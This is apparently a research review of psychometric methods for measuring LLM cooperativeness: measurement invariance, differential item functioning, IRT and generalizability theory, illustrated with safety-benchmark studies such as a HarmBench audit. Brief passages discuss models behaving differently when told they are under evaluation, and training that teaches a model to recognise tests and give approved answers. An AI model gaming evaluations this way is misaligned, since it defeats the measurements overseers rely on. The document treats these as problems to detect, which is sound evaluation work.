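With *partial invariance*, some items may differ between groups as long as others do not. Leitgöb and colleagues give the usual minimum as two items with equal loadings and intercepts. Some studies have found this insufficient, although a detailed 2019 simulation by Pokropek and colleagues found that it works under a range of conditions. Putnick and Bornstein found partial invariance in about a third of the tests they reviewed. It is difficult to choose which items to hold equal, and if a tester chooses the wrong two, their bias passes into the group's estimated cooperativeness.

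*Alignment* makes this choice automatically. Researchers start with a model in which every group has its own loadings and intercepts. Many sets of group averages fit the data equally well under this model, and the software picks the set that makes most loadings and intercepts nearly equal across groups and leaves only a few very different. As a rule of thumb, the method works if fewer than 20 per cent of the loadings and intercepts differ, though it has succeeded in some cases where half did.

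Alignment always yields the simplest explanation, which may be wrong. For example, suppose four items each have a loading of 0.20, and a provider's training has lowered its models' scores by 0.20 on three of them without changing the models' willingness to cooperate. Alignment would indicate that the models are one unit less cooperative and that the fourth item is unusually easy for them, when in fact the other three items are biased and the fourth is sound.

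A third method, *Bayesian approximate invariance*, assumes that loadings and intercepts differ only slightly between contexts instead of requiring them to be equal. It suits cases with many small differences that cancel out. A large difference distorts the results, because the method pulls the deviating item's estimate towards the average and pushes the other items' estimates away from their true values.

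*Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues, more radically, that invariance is the wrong standard for judging how well language models imitate human personalities, because human populations often fail it too. This is a fair point about tracking gradual improvement, since a pass-or-fail test is a poor tool for that. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to compare two scores, because a comparison between two human populations is also unreliable if the test works differently in each.

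### Repeated runs are not new respondents

These methods come from surveys of hundreds or thousands of people. What counts as a respondent is less clear with language models. Sühr and colleagues note that there is no consensus on whether to treat a language model as an individual or as a population from which each run draws a new member.

Treating each run as a respondent doesn't work for invariance tests of cooperativeness. Separate runs of one model with the same settings and prompt have the same disposition, so they differ only by chance, and a latent variable can't explain those differences. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem with a personality questionnaire in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. Even at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, the responses varied too little for factor analysis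 unless they gave the models invented personas or fixed the first answer.

*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found the same with questions that have right and wrong answers. Independent answers from a single model had no detectable common structure. Structure appeared when all the questions in one pass shared either a random seed (the number that starts the random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. A tester could easily have mistaken this structure for a trait.

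Personas create variation, but it comes from the tester's instructions. A factor found across a hundred personas describes how one model's answers change with those instructions and can't show how models from different providers differ.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that runs in fresh conversations can be independent draws from one model's range of outputs, but warns that counting them as separate participants makes results look more precise than they are. The standard correction, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, applies to language models, is the *design effect*:

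design effect = 1 + *ρ*(*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of runs per model, and *ρ* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between models. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative about the average. With 20 models, 100 runs each and *ρ* = 0.5, the design effect is 50.5, so the 2,000 responses are equivalent to about 40 independent ones. With 1,000 runs each, the 20,000 responses are still equivalent to about 40. More runs measure each model more precisely, but learning much more about models in general requires testing more models.

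### Few models, and many of them related

Fit indices are almost useless with as few AI models as the 25 in Affonso's study. Suppose a single latent variable fully explains the correlations among a test's six items. By the usual formulas, chance alone would still produce an RMSEA of 0.14 or more about 15 per cent of the time with 25 respondents, compared with 0.04 or more with 300. With 25 models, a change in RMSEA of 0.015 would therefore mostly reflect noise.

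Ordinary significance tests are also less reliable with few models. *GYROval* reports that the usual corrections for repeated responses need about 50 models to work properly. With 11 to 20 models, a test meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time gives them 8 to 12 per cent of the time.

Even a large collection of models may contain few independent ones. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. Many were further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a small number of original models. Counting them all as separate respondents exaggerates the precision of the results and biases them towards the largest model families.

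Models from different providers also resemble one another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On one leaderboard with 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Agreement was higher between models that shared a provider or architecture, and between more accurate models. One pair from two different companies agreed on 99.9 per cent of their shared errors, although neither company had announced a connection.

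Unrelated models would also show some of this agreement, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The evidence in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) is weaker still. It reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and suggests shared training data as one cause. But each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster, so two forecasters who always said 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors.

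All these studies concern knowledge or prediction, so they don't show that related models also cooperate similarly. That inference is plausible, though, because providers usually reuse training data and methods from one model to the next.

### Which tests still work

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) advises that researchers may need to establish invariance before interpreting differences between models, versions of a model, or sets of prompts. The tests they can run depend mainly on whether they are comparing contexts or providers.

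When the groups are contexts, the same language models appear in every group, but standard multi-group analysis assumes that each group has different respondents. Researchers who measure the same people at two points in time solve this by fitting one statistical model to both occasions and letting each person's scores correlate across them. For six items in two contexts, this requires estimating about 40 quantities, which is too many with data from 25 language models.

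A simpler check follows from the factor equation. Subtract each model's score on an item in the game from its score on the same item in the story:

change = difference in intercepts + difference in loadings × latent value + error

If the loadings are equal, every model's score should change by about the same amount, 0.30 in the worked example. If the story's loading is 0, a model at latent value 0 gains 0.30, a model at 1 gains 0.10 and a model at 2 loses 0.10. A tester can therefore plot the changes against the models' cooperativeness and see whether the line is flat. The tester has to estimate cooperativeness from other items, because a model that scored high on this one by luck will tend to score lower the second time.

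With 25 unrelated models and errors of about 0.15 in the changes, the slope of this line would have a margin of error of roughly 0.06. The tester could detect a loading that fell from 0.20 to 0, but not one that fell to 0.15. Shifts in the average are as easy to detect. The true margin is wider when models are related, and a tester can roughly estimate how much wider by repeating the analysis with one provider left out each time.

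Comparisons between providers are much harder. Affonso's 25 models came from seven developers, or three or four models each. With six items, each provider needs 18 parameters (six loadings, six intercepts and six error variances), so seven providers need 126, which would have to be estimated from only 150 average scores. Full multi-group tests are therefore impossible, and so is alignment, which starts from the same 126 parameters. Multilevel methods, which treat the groups as a sample from a larger population, need at least 30 to 50 groups.

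Approximate methods have a further problem when groups belong to families. Leitgöb and colleagues warn that both alignment and the Bayesian method then tend to treat the largest family as the norm and the others as deviations. Among language models, the provider that had released the most models would set the norm.

A simpler method, called *multiple indicators, multiple causes*, can sometimes work. Researchers fit a single factor equation to all the models and test whether a model's provider changes its score on an item beyond what the latent variable predicts. The basic version assumes equal loadings and tests only the intercepts. In the worked example, researchers would use it to test for the drop of 0.20 in one provider's workplace scores. With four models from that provider, 21 from its rivals and errors of 0.15, the margin of error would be about 0.17, so only a bias as large as the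 one in the example would be detectable. Tests of single items work the same way.

No published study seems to have applied multi-group invariance tests to cooperation scores across contexts or providers, so these calculations show only what such a study could achieve.

One of two further checks against misleading fits is to predict responses that the researchers held back. Hardy and colleagues compared six ways of grouping leaderboard questions under latent variables. The most flexible version had the best RMSEA, at 0.04, but it scored only 0.77 at telling right answers from wrong ones in held-back data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler version had an RMSEA of 0.05 but scored 0.95.

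The other check is to shuffle the items at random and repeat the analysis. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared the loadings of a work-engagement questionnaire in people and in 37 language models. It used a similarity index on which values of 0.85 or higher are conventionally taken to mean that two structures are the same. For 10 of the models, the similarity was no higher than shuffled items could produce, even where it passed 0.85.

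### Whether a good fit shows that a trait exists

A cooperation test could pass all these checks even if models had no attribute of cooperativeness that caused the scores, because different causes can produce the same pattern of correlations. Borsboom and colleagues require such an attribute.

Meredith analysed 12 mental tests taken by 86 women and 71 men. When he combined the sexes, three latent variables did not fit well enough, so he needed a fourth, which was the difference between the women and the men and made no sense as a mental ability. A latent variable fitted to scores from two providers' AI models could likewise reflect the provider, and researchers might call it cooperativeness if one provider's models happened to cooperate more.

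Something similar has happened with language models. Across 24 models, Ali found that the strongest pattern in multiple-choice answers, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When he rotated the answer options, the pattern followed the letters, not the questions. It depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. The remaining pattern was only marginally stronger than chance, and he traced it to that same model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

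Reliability is no better evidence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which personality scales given to language models looked internally consistent even though the intended factors fitted the responses very badly. Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, complains that researchers who test invariance have long neglected to test the configural model they start from. If that model is wrong, finding equal loadings in two groups is of little use.

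Defenders of these methods can reply that a bad fit can count against a trait, and that a theory becomes more credible when it survives many chances to fail, so a good fit doesn't need to prove that the trait exists. Sühr and colleagues give the example of working memory, the ability to hold and use information for a short time. Psychologists proposed it in 1974 and needed decades of experiments to establish that it was related to but distinct from short-term memory.

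With language models, researchers can also intervene on the supposed cause. They might train a model further in a way that should make it more willing to cooperate, or alter its internal activity directly. If the latent value rises by 1, the factor equation predicts that items with loadings of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 should rise by those amounts, including items unlike anything in the new training. A preference for certain answer letters would not produce that pattern once the tester had shuffled the letters.

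This is a stronger test than any comparison of fit, but training could also raise all the scores by teaching a model to recognise cooperation tests and pick the approved answer. Researchers therefore also need to predict that greater willingness to give something up for others should not change how well the model calculates payoffs, and should still affect its choices when nothing in the task resembles a test.

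## Differential item functioning in AI benchmarks

A single item can favour one provider's models even when the other items in a test work the same way for all models. Suppose a provider trained its models on many stories about overfishing in which restraint leads to good outcomes. In a benchmark story about a shared fishery, those models might cooperate more often than other models that are equally cooperative overall. Psychometricians use the term *differential item functioning* (DIF) for a difference between groups on one item that remains after researchers match the groups on the construct. The simplest DIF tests examine one item at a time and estimate only a few quantities, so with a small collection of language models they are easier to attempt than multi-group tests of measurement invariance.

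### The item response curve

Item response theory is a set of statistical models that predict how a respondent will answer each item. Most studies of AI benchmarks use the *two-parameter logistic* curve:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *P* is the probability that a language model cooperates on the item, and *θ* (theta) is the model's value on the latent variable. The item's *difficulty*, *b*, is the latent value at which a model cooperates half the time. An item is difficult if only very cooperative models cooperate on it, perhaps because cooperating requires a large sacrifice. The item's *discrimination*, *a*, sets how steeply the curve rises and corresponds to a loading.

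| Latent value | Discrimination 1, difficulty 0 | Discrimination 2, difficulty 0 | Discrimination 1, difficulty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 12% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 73% |

The item in the middle column separates models near 0 well, but it barely distinguishes a model at 2 from one at 3, since both nearly always cooperate. A simpler version, the *Rasch* curve, gives every item the same discrimination. A *three-parameter* version adds a minimum value for *P*, because even a weak candidate sometimes guesses the right answer on a multiple-choice test.

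Discrimination varies widely between items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva et al., 2026) fitted two-parameter curves to six safety benchmarks. On each benchmark, the latent values ranked the models almost exactly as the plain percentages did, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. But the standard deviation of the discriminations was between 46 and 97 per cent of their average, so some items carried far more information than others. On one benchmark, 67 of 77 models behaved safely more than 95 per cent of the time, yet their latent values ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Because that range depends on the few prompts these models failed, the differences between them are less certain than it suggests.

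### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

DIF is easiest to describe in terms of *odds*, the probability of cooperating divided by the probability of defecting. A model that cooperates 80 per cent of the time has odds of 4. Taking logarithms turns the two-parameter curve into a straight line:

log odds = *aθ* + *d*

where *d* is −*ab*. A second group of models may have a different intercept on the same item, a different discrimination, or both. In *Differential Item Functioning*, a review by Wallin and Huang (2026), the gap between the groups is

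difference in log odds = *δ* + *γθ*

where *δ* (delta) is the difference in intercepts and *γ* (gamma) the difference in discriminations. If *γ* is zero, the gap is the same at every latent value, and the DIF is *uniform*. If *γ* is not zero, the gap depends on how cooperative the models are, and the DIF is *non-uniform*.

When the gap in log odds is uniform, the gap in percentage points still varies with the latent value. Suppose *a* is 1 in both groups, and the intercept *d* is 0 in the first group and −1 in the second. At latent value 0, models cooperate 50 per cent of the time in the first group and 27 per cent in the second. At latent value 3, the figures are 95 and 88 per cent.

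Comparing average cooperation rates can miss non-uniform DIF. Suppose an item has difficulty 0 for both groups, but a discrimination of 1 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. At a latent value of 2, the first group cooperates 88 per cent of the time and the second 73 per cent. At −2, the first cooperates 12 per cent of the time and the second 27 per cent. If the models in each group are spread symmetrically around 0, the two groups have the same average cooperation rate on the item.

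As with measurement invariance, groups can differ in their average scores without any DIF. For example, less cooperative models might cooperate on an item 20 per cent of the time and more cooperative models 80 per cent, whoever trained them. If one provider has 15 of the less cooperative models and 5 of the more cooperative ones, and another has 5 and 15, the first provider's models will cooperate 35 per cent of the time on average and the second's 65 per cent, even though the item works the same way for both.

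There is good reason to expect DIF among language models because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, providers fine-tune their models to different degrees and on different data. Training a model on legal questions could raise its score on a general knowledge benchmark, but they think it would be absurd to say the training had raised the model's general intelligence.

DIF also doesn't prove that an item is faulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) used language models to predict DIF from the text of 42,180 items in American school tests. Many of the predictive words came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose.

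### Three tests for DIF

The *Mantel-Haenszel* test sorts respondents into bands by overall score and compares the groups within each band. In this invented example, a tester has 20 models from each of two providers and divides them into a low and a high band according to how often they cooperate on the whole test. On one item they choose as follows:

| | Provider A cooperates | Provider A defects | Provider B cooperates | Provider B defects |
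|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low band** | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| **High band** | 6 | 4 | 9 | 1 |

For each band, the tester multiplies A's cooperators by B's defectors and divides by the number of models in the band. This gives 2 × 5 / 20 = 0.5 in the low band and 6 × 1 / 20 = 0.3 in the high band, or 0.8 in total. The tester does the same with A's defectors and B's cooperators, which gives 8 × 5 / 20 = 2.0 and 4 × 9 / 20 = 1.8, or 3.8 in total. The *common odds ratio*, which would be 1 if there were no DIF, is 0.8 / 3.8, or about 0.21. Among models with similar overall scores, the odds that provider A's models cooperate on this item are therefore about a fifth of the odds for provider B's.

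The difference is large, but the evidence for it is weak. The usual formula gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of 0.05 to 0.97. By a convention from American school testing, DIF is large if the natural logarithm of the ratio, multiplied by −2.35, has an absolute value that is at least 1.5 and significantly greater than 1. Here the result is 3.7, which meets the first condition but, with only 40 models, fails the second.

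*Logistic regression* replaces the bands with a continuous score:

log odds = constant + *β* × score + *γ* × provider + *κ* × score × provider

A nonzero *γ* indicates uniform DIF, and a nonzero *κ* (kappa) indicates non-uniform DIF, which the Mantel-Haenszel ratio can miss. If the tester codes the low band as 0 and the high band as 1, the example gives −1.39 for *γ* and −0.41 for *κ*. The standard error of *κ* is about 1.6, so the data provide almost no evidence about whether the DIF is uniform.

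The most detailed method is to compare *item curves*. Researchers fit a curve to the item in each group, then test whether the curves differ. They can check how much worse the fit becomes when both groups share one curve, or divide the difference between the groups' parameters by its standard error. This method has the advantage of matching models on the latent variable instead of a raw score. Wallin and Huang explain that a total score contains all the information in the responses about the latent value only if all items discriminate equally. However, the method requires more estimates for each item, and researchers must first put both groups on the same scale.

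### The anchor problem

All three tests compare an item with *anchor items*, which link the two groups and which the tester assumes to be sound. In a Mantel-Haenszel test, every item in the matching score acts as an anchor.

Suppose a test has ten items, each with a discrimination of 1, and one provider's training lowers its models' log odds of cooperating by 1 on every item without changing their willingness to cooperate. The models get lower totals, and their responses look exactly as they would if the models were one unit less willing to cooperate. A tester who matches on total score will compare one of these models that cooperated on six items with a rival that also cooperated on six. The two have the same chance of cooperating on each item, so the tester finds no differential item functioning.

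Adding any number *c* to one group's latent values and subtracting *ac* from its intercept on every item, where *a* is the item's slope, leaves all the predictions unchanged. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, note that this is the only ambiguity when there is uniform DIF, three or more items and very large groups. Knowing one item that is free of DIF would remove the ambiguity, but larger samples cannot.

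Choosing the wrong anchor can distort both the item results and the comparison between groups. Wallin and Huang give an example with five items whose intercepts differ between two groups by 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher mistakenly uses the fifth item as the anchor, the differences become −0.8, −0.8, −0.8, −0.2 and 0. The three unbiased items then look biased, the most biased item looks unbiased, and the second group's average latent value rises by 0.8. Both sets of values fit the data equally well.

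Researchers who don't know which items are free of DIF often start with all of them as anchors, drop those that show DIF, and repeat the analysis until the set stops changing. Wallin and Huang warn that the final set can still contain biased items, because researchers test the items in each round against the previous round's anchors.

Chen and colleagues instead choose the shift that minimizes the sum of the absolute DIF effects. If all items discriminate equally, this sets the median effect to zero. In the five-item example the median is already 0, so the method gives the right answer. It always works when more than half of the items are free of DIF. But like alignment, it can wrongly flag the unbiased items if most of the others share a bias.

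That assumption is reasonable for a school exam, where experts have reviewed every question and expect only a few bad ones. It is riskier for cooperation tests because providers train their models to be helpful and agreeable in general, which could shift most of the items at once.

Information from outside the responses is more reliable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) treats a question as a broken anchor if some models memorised it in training. It compares each model's answer to the published wording with its answer to a paraphrase that requires the same skill. A model that memorised the question should do better on the original. A cooperation tester could likewise compare answers to a textbook prisoner's dilemma and a reworded one, and use as anchors only items whose results don't change with the wording. This check will miss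 memorisation if models recognise the dilemma in both versions.

### An audit of HarmBench

The nearest applied case concerns HarmBench, a set of prompts that ask for harmful material, which a model passes by refusing. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether a single attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests, could explain the scores.

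Stewart and colleagues used data from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University. Four of its five benchmarks might measure this tendency, but on three of them nearly every model passed nearly every prompt. Models differed enough to analyse only on HarmBench, where the average pass rate was 67 per cent. Two language models had graded each answer on a five-point scale, and Stewart and colleagues counted a pass only if both gave full marks. That left 398 usable items and 81 models.

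The items are of three types: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 harmful requests placed in a longer scenario, and 100 requests for copyrighted text.

The researchers first tested how many latent variables are needed to explain the responses. They hid a fifth of the responses, fitted statistical models to the rest, and predicted the hidden ones. They repeated this for five splits of the data. Their main measure, *log-loss*, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the statistical model gave to the actual response. Perfect predictions score 0, and always predicting 50 per cent scores 0.69.

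| Statistical model | Log-loss on hidden responses |
|---|---|
| One dimension, two-parameter curves | 0.470 |
| One dimension, Rasch curves | 0.330 |
| One dimension, three-parameter curves | 0.322 |
| Two to ten unnamed dimensions, two-parameter curves | 0.282 to 0.287 |
| Three named dimensions (direct, scenario, copyright), two-parameter curves | 0.258 |
| Seven named dimensions (topics), two-parameter curves | 0.255 |

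The fall from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case against a single dimension. Rasch curves are a special case of two-parameter curves, so two-parameter curves should fit the responses used for fitting at least as well. The audit's fit statistics imply that they fitted much worse, which suggests that the estimation went wrong. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reports trouble with the same software and estimation method. The discriminations it produced for two-parameter curves correlated at only 0.13 with those from a second method, although the two methods agreed closely on Rasch difficulties.

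The best one-dimensional version, which scored 0.322, is a fairer comparison. The three-dimensional version still predicted better in all five splits. It also did better when every curve was a Rasch curve (0.263, against 0.330 for one dimension). The case against a single attribute is therefore sound, but weaker than the largest gap suggests.

Much of the gap comes from the copyright items. Performance on these correlated at 0.45 with performance on direct requests and at 0.60 with performance on scenarios, while direct requests and scenarios correlated at 0.79 with each other. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised that text. When they removed the copyright items, two dimensions still beat one in every split, but only by 0.278 to 0.293.

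They then tested for DIF between 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models, the only developers with at least eight models each among those they could compare. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated refusal ability and calculated a Mantel-Haenszel ratio for every item. To set a cutoff, they simulated 5,000 response tables in which no item had DIF and recorded the most extreme ratio in each. They flagged an item only if its ratio was more extreme than 95 per cent of those recorded. They also ran a logistic regression with continuous ability estimates, and counted how many items exceeded a more lenient cutoff, which about 5 per cent of items without DIF would exceed by chance.

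| Ability estimate used for matching | Mantel-Haenszel, strict | Logistic regression, strict | Mantel-Haenszel, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all 398 items | 13 | 17 | 94 |
| Separate scores for the three types | 1 | 2 | 50 |
| Expected by chance, lenient cutoff | | | about 20 |

Most of the flags under the strict cutoff disappeared when the researchers matched the models on the narrower scores. When they used seven scores, one for each topic, the Mantel-Haenszel test still flagged two items, both on cybercrime. Logistic regression still flagged five, four on cybercrime and one on misinformation.

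Combining different attributes in one score can produce DIF flags of this kind. Suppose a cooperation test has ten items on giving and ten on coordination. Provider A's models pass 8 giving items and 4 coordination items, while provider B's pass 4 giving items and 8 coordination items. All score 12 in total, so a tester would treat them as equally cooperative. On a typical giving item, A's models would pass 80 per cent of the time and B's 40 per cent, an odds ratio of 6. The pattern would reverse on the coordination items. For the giving items, matching models on the giving score alone would avoid the false comparison.

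The audit fits this explanation but does not prove it. Each narrower score comes from the same items the researchers were testing, which is the anchor problem again. If one developer had trained its models to resist a whole class of requests, the narrower score would have absorbed the difference. The lenient counts also fell only from 94 to 50, well above the roughly 20 expected by chance.

Some of those extra flags may have more mundane causes. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity of models from one developer may have inflated the DIF under the single score. The groups were also small, with 11 Anthropic models split into three bands, or fewer than four per band on average. Language models did the grading, so an item could also look biased because the graders misjudged one developer's style of refusal.

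A second comparison, between 48 models available only through their companies and 33 models with downloadable weights, found no items with DIF under the strict cutoff, even though the first group passed 78 per cent of the items and the second passed 51 per cent. The difference in average scores was fairly even across the items, relative to their difficulty. The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic models produced 13 flags, although their averages were close, at 87 and 89 per cent.

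### Whether safety benchmarks share one attribute

HarmBench is one benchmark, but a cooperation score might combine several. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items. They estimated a latent value for each model on each benchmark, then looked for common factors in these values for the 134 models with complete data.

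One factor explained 47 per cent of the variation between models, two explained 69 per cent and three 77 per cent. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They consider it well established that there are at least two factors, but not that there is a third, because their criteria gave conflicting results on it.

Of the three benchmarks on refusal strictness, OR-Bench-Hard measures the opposite of the other two, because it rewards a model for answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with the other two benchmarks. Averaging the three scores therefore hid much of the difference between strict and lenient models. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores raised the average correlation among the three benchmarks from −0.18 to 0.78.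 A cooperation benchmark could have the same problem if it rewarded forgiving a defector in one task and retaliating in another.

An experiment in the same study shows the anchor problem in real models. The researchers told some models that they were under evaluation and should be extremely cautious. They then looked for *poor person fit*, an unlikely pattern of answers like passing hard items and failing easy ones. When models became cautious only in one category or after a trigger phrase, the method flagged 90 to 97 per cent of the runs. When models became cautious on everything, it flagged 35 per cent, because a model that refuses more often on all items looks like one with a stronger tendency to refuse. The researchers caught 84 per cent of those runs by comparing each model with its own earlier score.

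Even this many models was barely enough to estimate the curves. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into random halves, chose the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half, and re-estimated their discrimination in the other. On HarmBench, the items kept only 38 per cent of their discrimination. They kept 76 per cent when the estimation used assumptions that pulled extreme estimates towards ordinary values.

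### Whether item parameters survive translation

Dhar and colleagues studied how item difficulty and discrimination change when the same questions appear in another language. They tested 102 models on 250 arithmetic word problems in 11 languages, and 103 models on 400 general knowledge questions in seven languages. They estimated item parameters separately for each language.

Item difficulty was moderately consistent across languages. When difficulty was estimated with Rasch curves, the rank correlation between two languages averaged 0.50 for arithmetic and 0.52 for general knowledge. The correlation was higher for related languages, such as German and Russian (0.72 in arithmetic), than for French and Telugu (0.19).

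Discrimination hardly carried over between languages, with an average correlation of about 0.10 on both benchmarks. Noise alone can't explain this. When the researchers split the models into halves and estimated the arithmetic items' discrimination from each half in the same language, the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61. The standard correction for using half the models raises this to about 0.76, which is the correlation to expect between languages if discrimination were equally stable across them. An item that separates strong models from weak ones in English may therefore fail to do so in Japanese, which casts doubt on even metric invariance.

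The researchers also tested whether each item's difficulty shifted relative to English. On average, 48 per cent of the arithmetic items and 32 per cent of the general knowledge items showed DIF. The rate was highest in Swahili, at 69 per cent for general knowledge. For items with DIF, the shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 38 percentage points for a model whose ability matched the item's difficulty.

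These percentages depend on the choice of anchors. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors, and tested only the rest. Because this left out the most stable items, the tested items were bound to look worse than the benchmark as a whole. If none of the 63 arithmetic anchors functioned differently across languages, the rate for all 250 items would be 36 per cent.

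In their results, difficulty ranks carried over best in the scientific subjects, yet the science and engineering questions had the highest rate of DIF, at 45 per cent. Both results can hold because a question can keep its rank even when the gaps in difficulty between questions change.

All these questions have right answers, and the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems. The results don't measure how translation affects cooperation. But if item discrimination is this unstable for arithmetic, whose content barely changes in translation, it would be surprising if it were stable for stories about trust and fairness.

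### How to test cooperation items for DIF

No published study appears to have tested cooperation items for DIF, but existing methods would allow it.

The items should be similar enough to combine into one score. A tester might choose 20 decisions about whether to give something up for another player and leave coordination tasks for a separate test. Before looking at responses, the tester would decide whether to compare providers, languages or wordings. Each language model would answer every item several times, and the tester would treat its cooperation rate on each item as one observation.

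To test an item, the tester would match models on the other 19, ideally using anchors that had already passed a paraphrase check. The cutoff for flagging an item would come from simulations without DIF, in which related models should give similar answers. The simulations in the HarmBench audit did not include this similarity. The tester would then check whether flagged items show the same pattern in other models. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) did this for capability benchmarks by estimating the effects of model family separately in two halves of the data, and found enough stable items to study 50 from each of five benchmarks.

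Comparing providers this way requires far more models than cooperation studies have used. Affonso had three or four per developer. Suppose two providers have four models each, all equally cooperative overall, and on one item all four of the first provider's models cooperate more often than any of the second's. Chance would produce a complete separation like this, in either direction, 2 times in 70, or about 3 per cent of the time. A tester who checked two items and corrected for testing both would need a probability below 2.5 per cent, so this result would not be significant. Extra runs of the same models wouldn't help, because the separation is already complete.

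Testing more models would help, but there may not be enough of them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the odds ratio of 0.21 in the worked example, with a correction for 20 items, a tester would need about 150 models, or 75 from each provider. The largest developer in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' collection had 36 models.

Matching also requires that the providers' scores overlap. In Affonso's games, cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 per cent over four generations, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent. OpenAI's newest models cannot be matched on cooperation with the most cooperative models from Google or Anthropic. Affonso found that provider best predicted how much a model cooperated, but without matching, we cannot tell how much of the difference between providers comes from particular items.

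*Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that under two-parameter curves, a model with a higher latent value has a higher predicted chance of success on *every* item. If one model cooperates in stories but not in matrix games and another does the opposite, one latent value per model cannot capture both patterns. The paper's method adds a distance between each model and each item, so some items can suit some models better, and the models don't have to be grouped in advance.

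As with invariance, comparing wordings or languages is much more practical, because every model can answer both versions. Suppose translation lowers cooperation by 10 percentage points on most items and by 40 on one story. The extra 30 points are the story's DIF relative to the other items. If that extra change varies between models with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of its mean across 25 unrelated models is 6 points, so the tester could easily detect the DIF even after correcting for testing 20 items.

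*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) comes close to this design. It calculates the difference between each model's Chinese and English answers to each item. The paper does not present these differences as conventional DIF because it does not adjust for a latent trait. To look for DIF in cooperation items, a tester would also have to subtract each model's change on the anchors.

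## Separating a model's disposition from its situation

A test can rank models wrongly if it covers a context in which some models behave unusually, even when every item works the same way for every provider. Researchers can estimate how serious this problem is with *generalizability theory*, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. They work out how much of the variation in scores comes from the models, the contexts and chance, then use the result to predict how similar the ranking would be in other contexts.

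### Four sources of variation

Suppose several models play in several contexts, and play more than once in each. Every score is then a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + context effect + interaction + noise

A model effect is the gap between one model's average and the overall average, and a context effect is the same gap for a context. The interaction is the difference between a model's average in one context and the value predicted by adding these two effects to the overall average. Noise is the difference between a single run's score and the model's average in that context.

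For example, suppose Model X cooperates 70 per cent of the time in a matrix game and 50 per cent in a story, while Model Y cooperates 30 per cent of the time in the game and 50 per cent in the story. The overall average is 50 per cent. X averages 60 and Y averages 40, so their effects are +10 and −10 points. Neither context has an effect, because both average 50. Adding X's effect to the overall average gives an expected rate of 60 per cent in the game. X's actual rate is 70, so its interaction with the game is +10 points.

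| Source with a large share of the variance | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| **Model** | Models keep roughly the same order everywhere, as they would if they differed in a trait |
| **Context** | All models rise and fall together, so rankings hold but scores from different tests are not comparable |
| **Interaction** | The gaps between models, and often their order, depend on the context |
| **Noise** | The same model gives different results when the tester repeats the test |

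### Why more runs do not replace more contexts

The *generalizability coefficient* for ranking models is

model variance / (model variance + interaction variance / contexts + noise variance / (contexts × runs))

The generalizability coefficient is roughly the correlation to expect between the models' scores in one set of contexts and their scores in another set of the same size. Its formula omits the context variance, which doesn't affect the models' ranking. A tester who wanted to know a model's actual level of cooperation would have to add the context variance, divided by the number of contexts, to the denominator.

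If cooperation rates range from 0 to 1, for example, a model variance of 0.02, an interaction variance of 0.04 and a noise variance of 0.01 would correspond to standard deviations of 14, 20 and 10 percentage points.

| Contexts | Runs in each | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.001) | 0.33 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.04 + 0.0001) | 0.33 |
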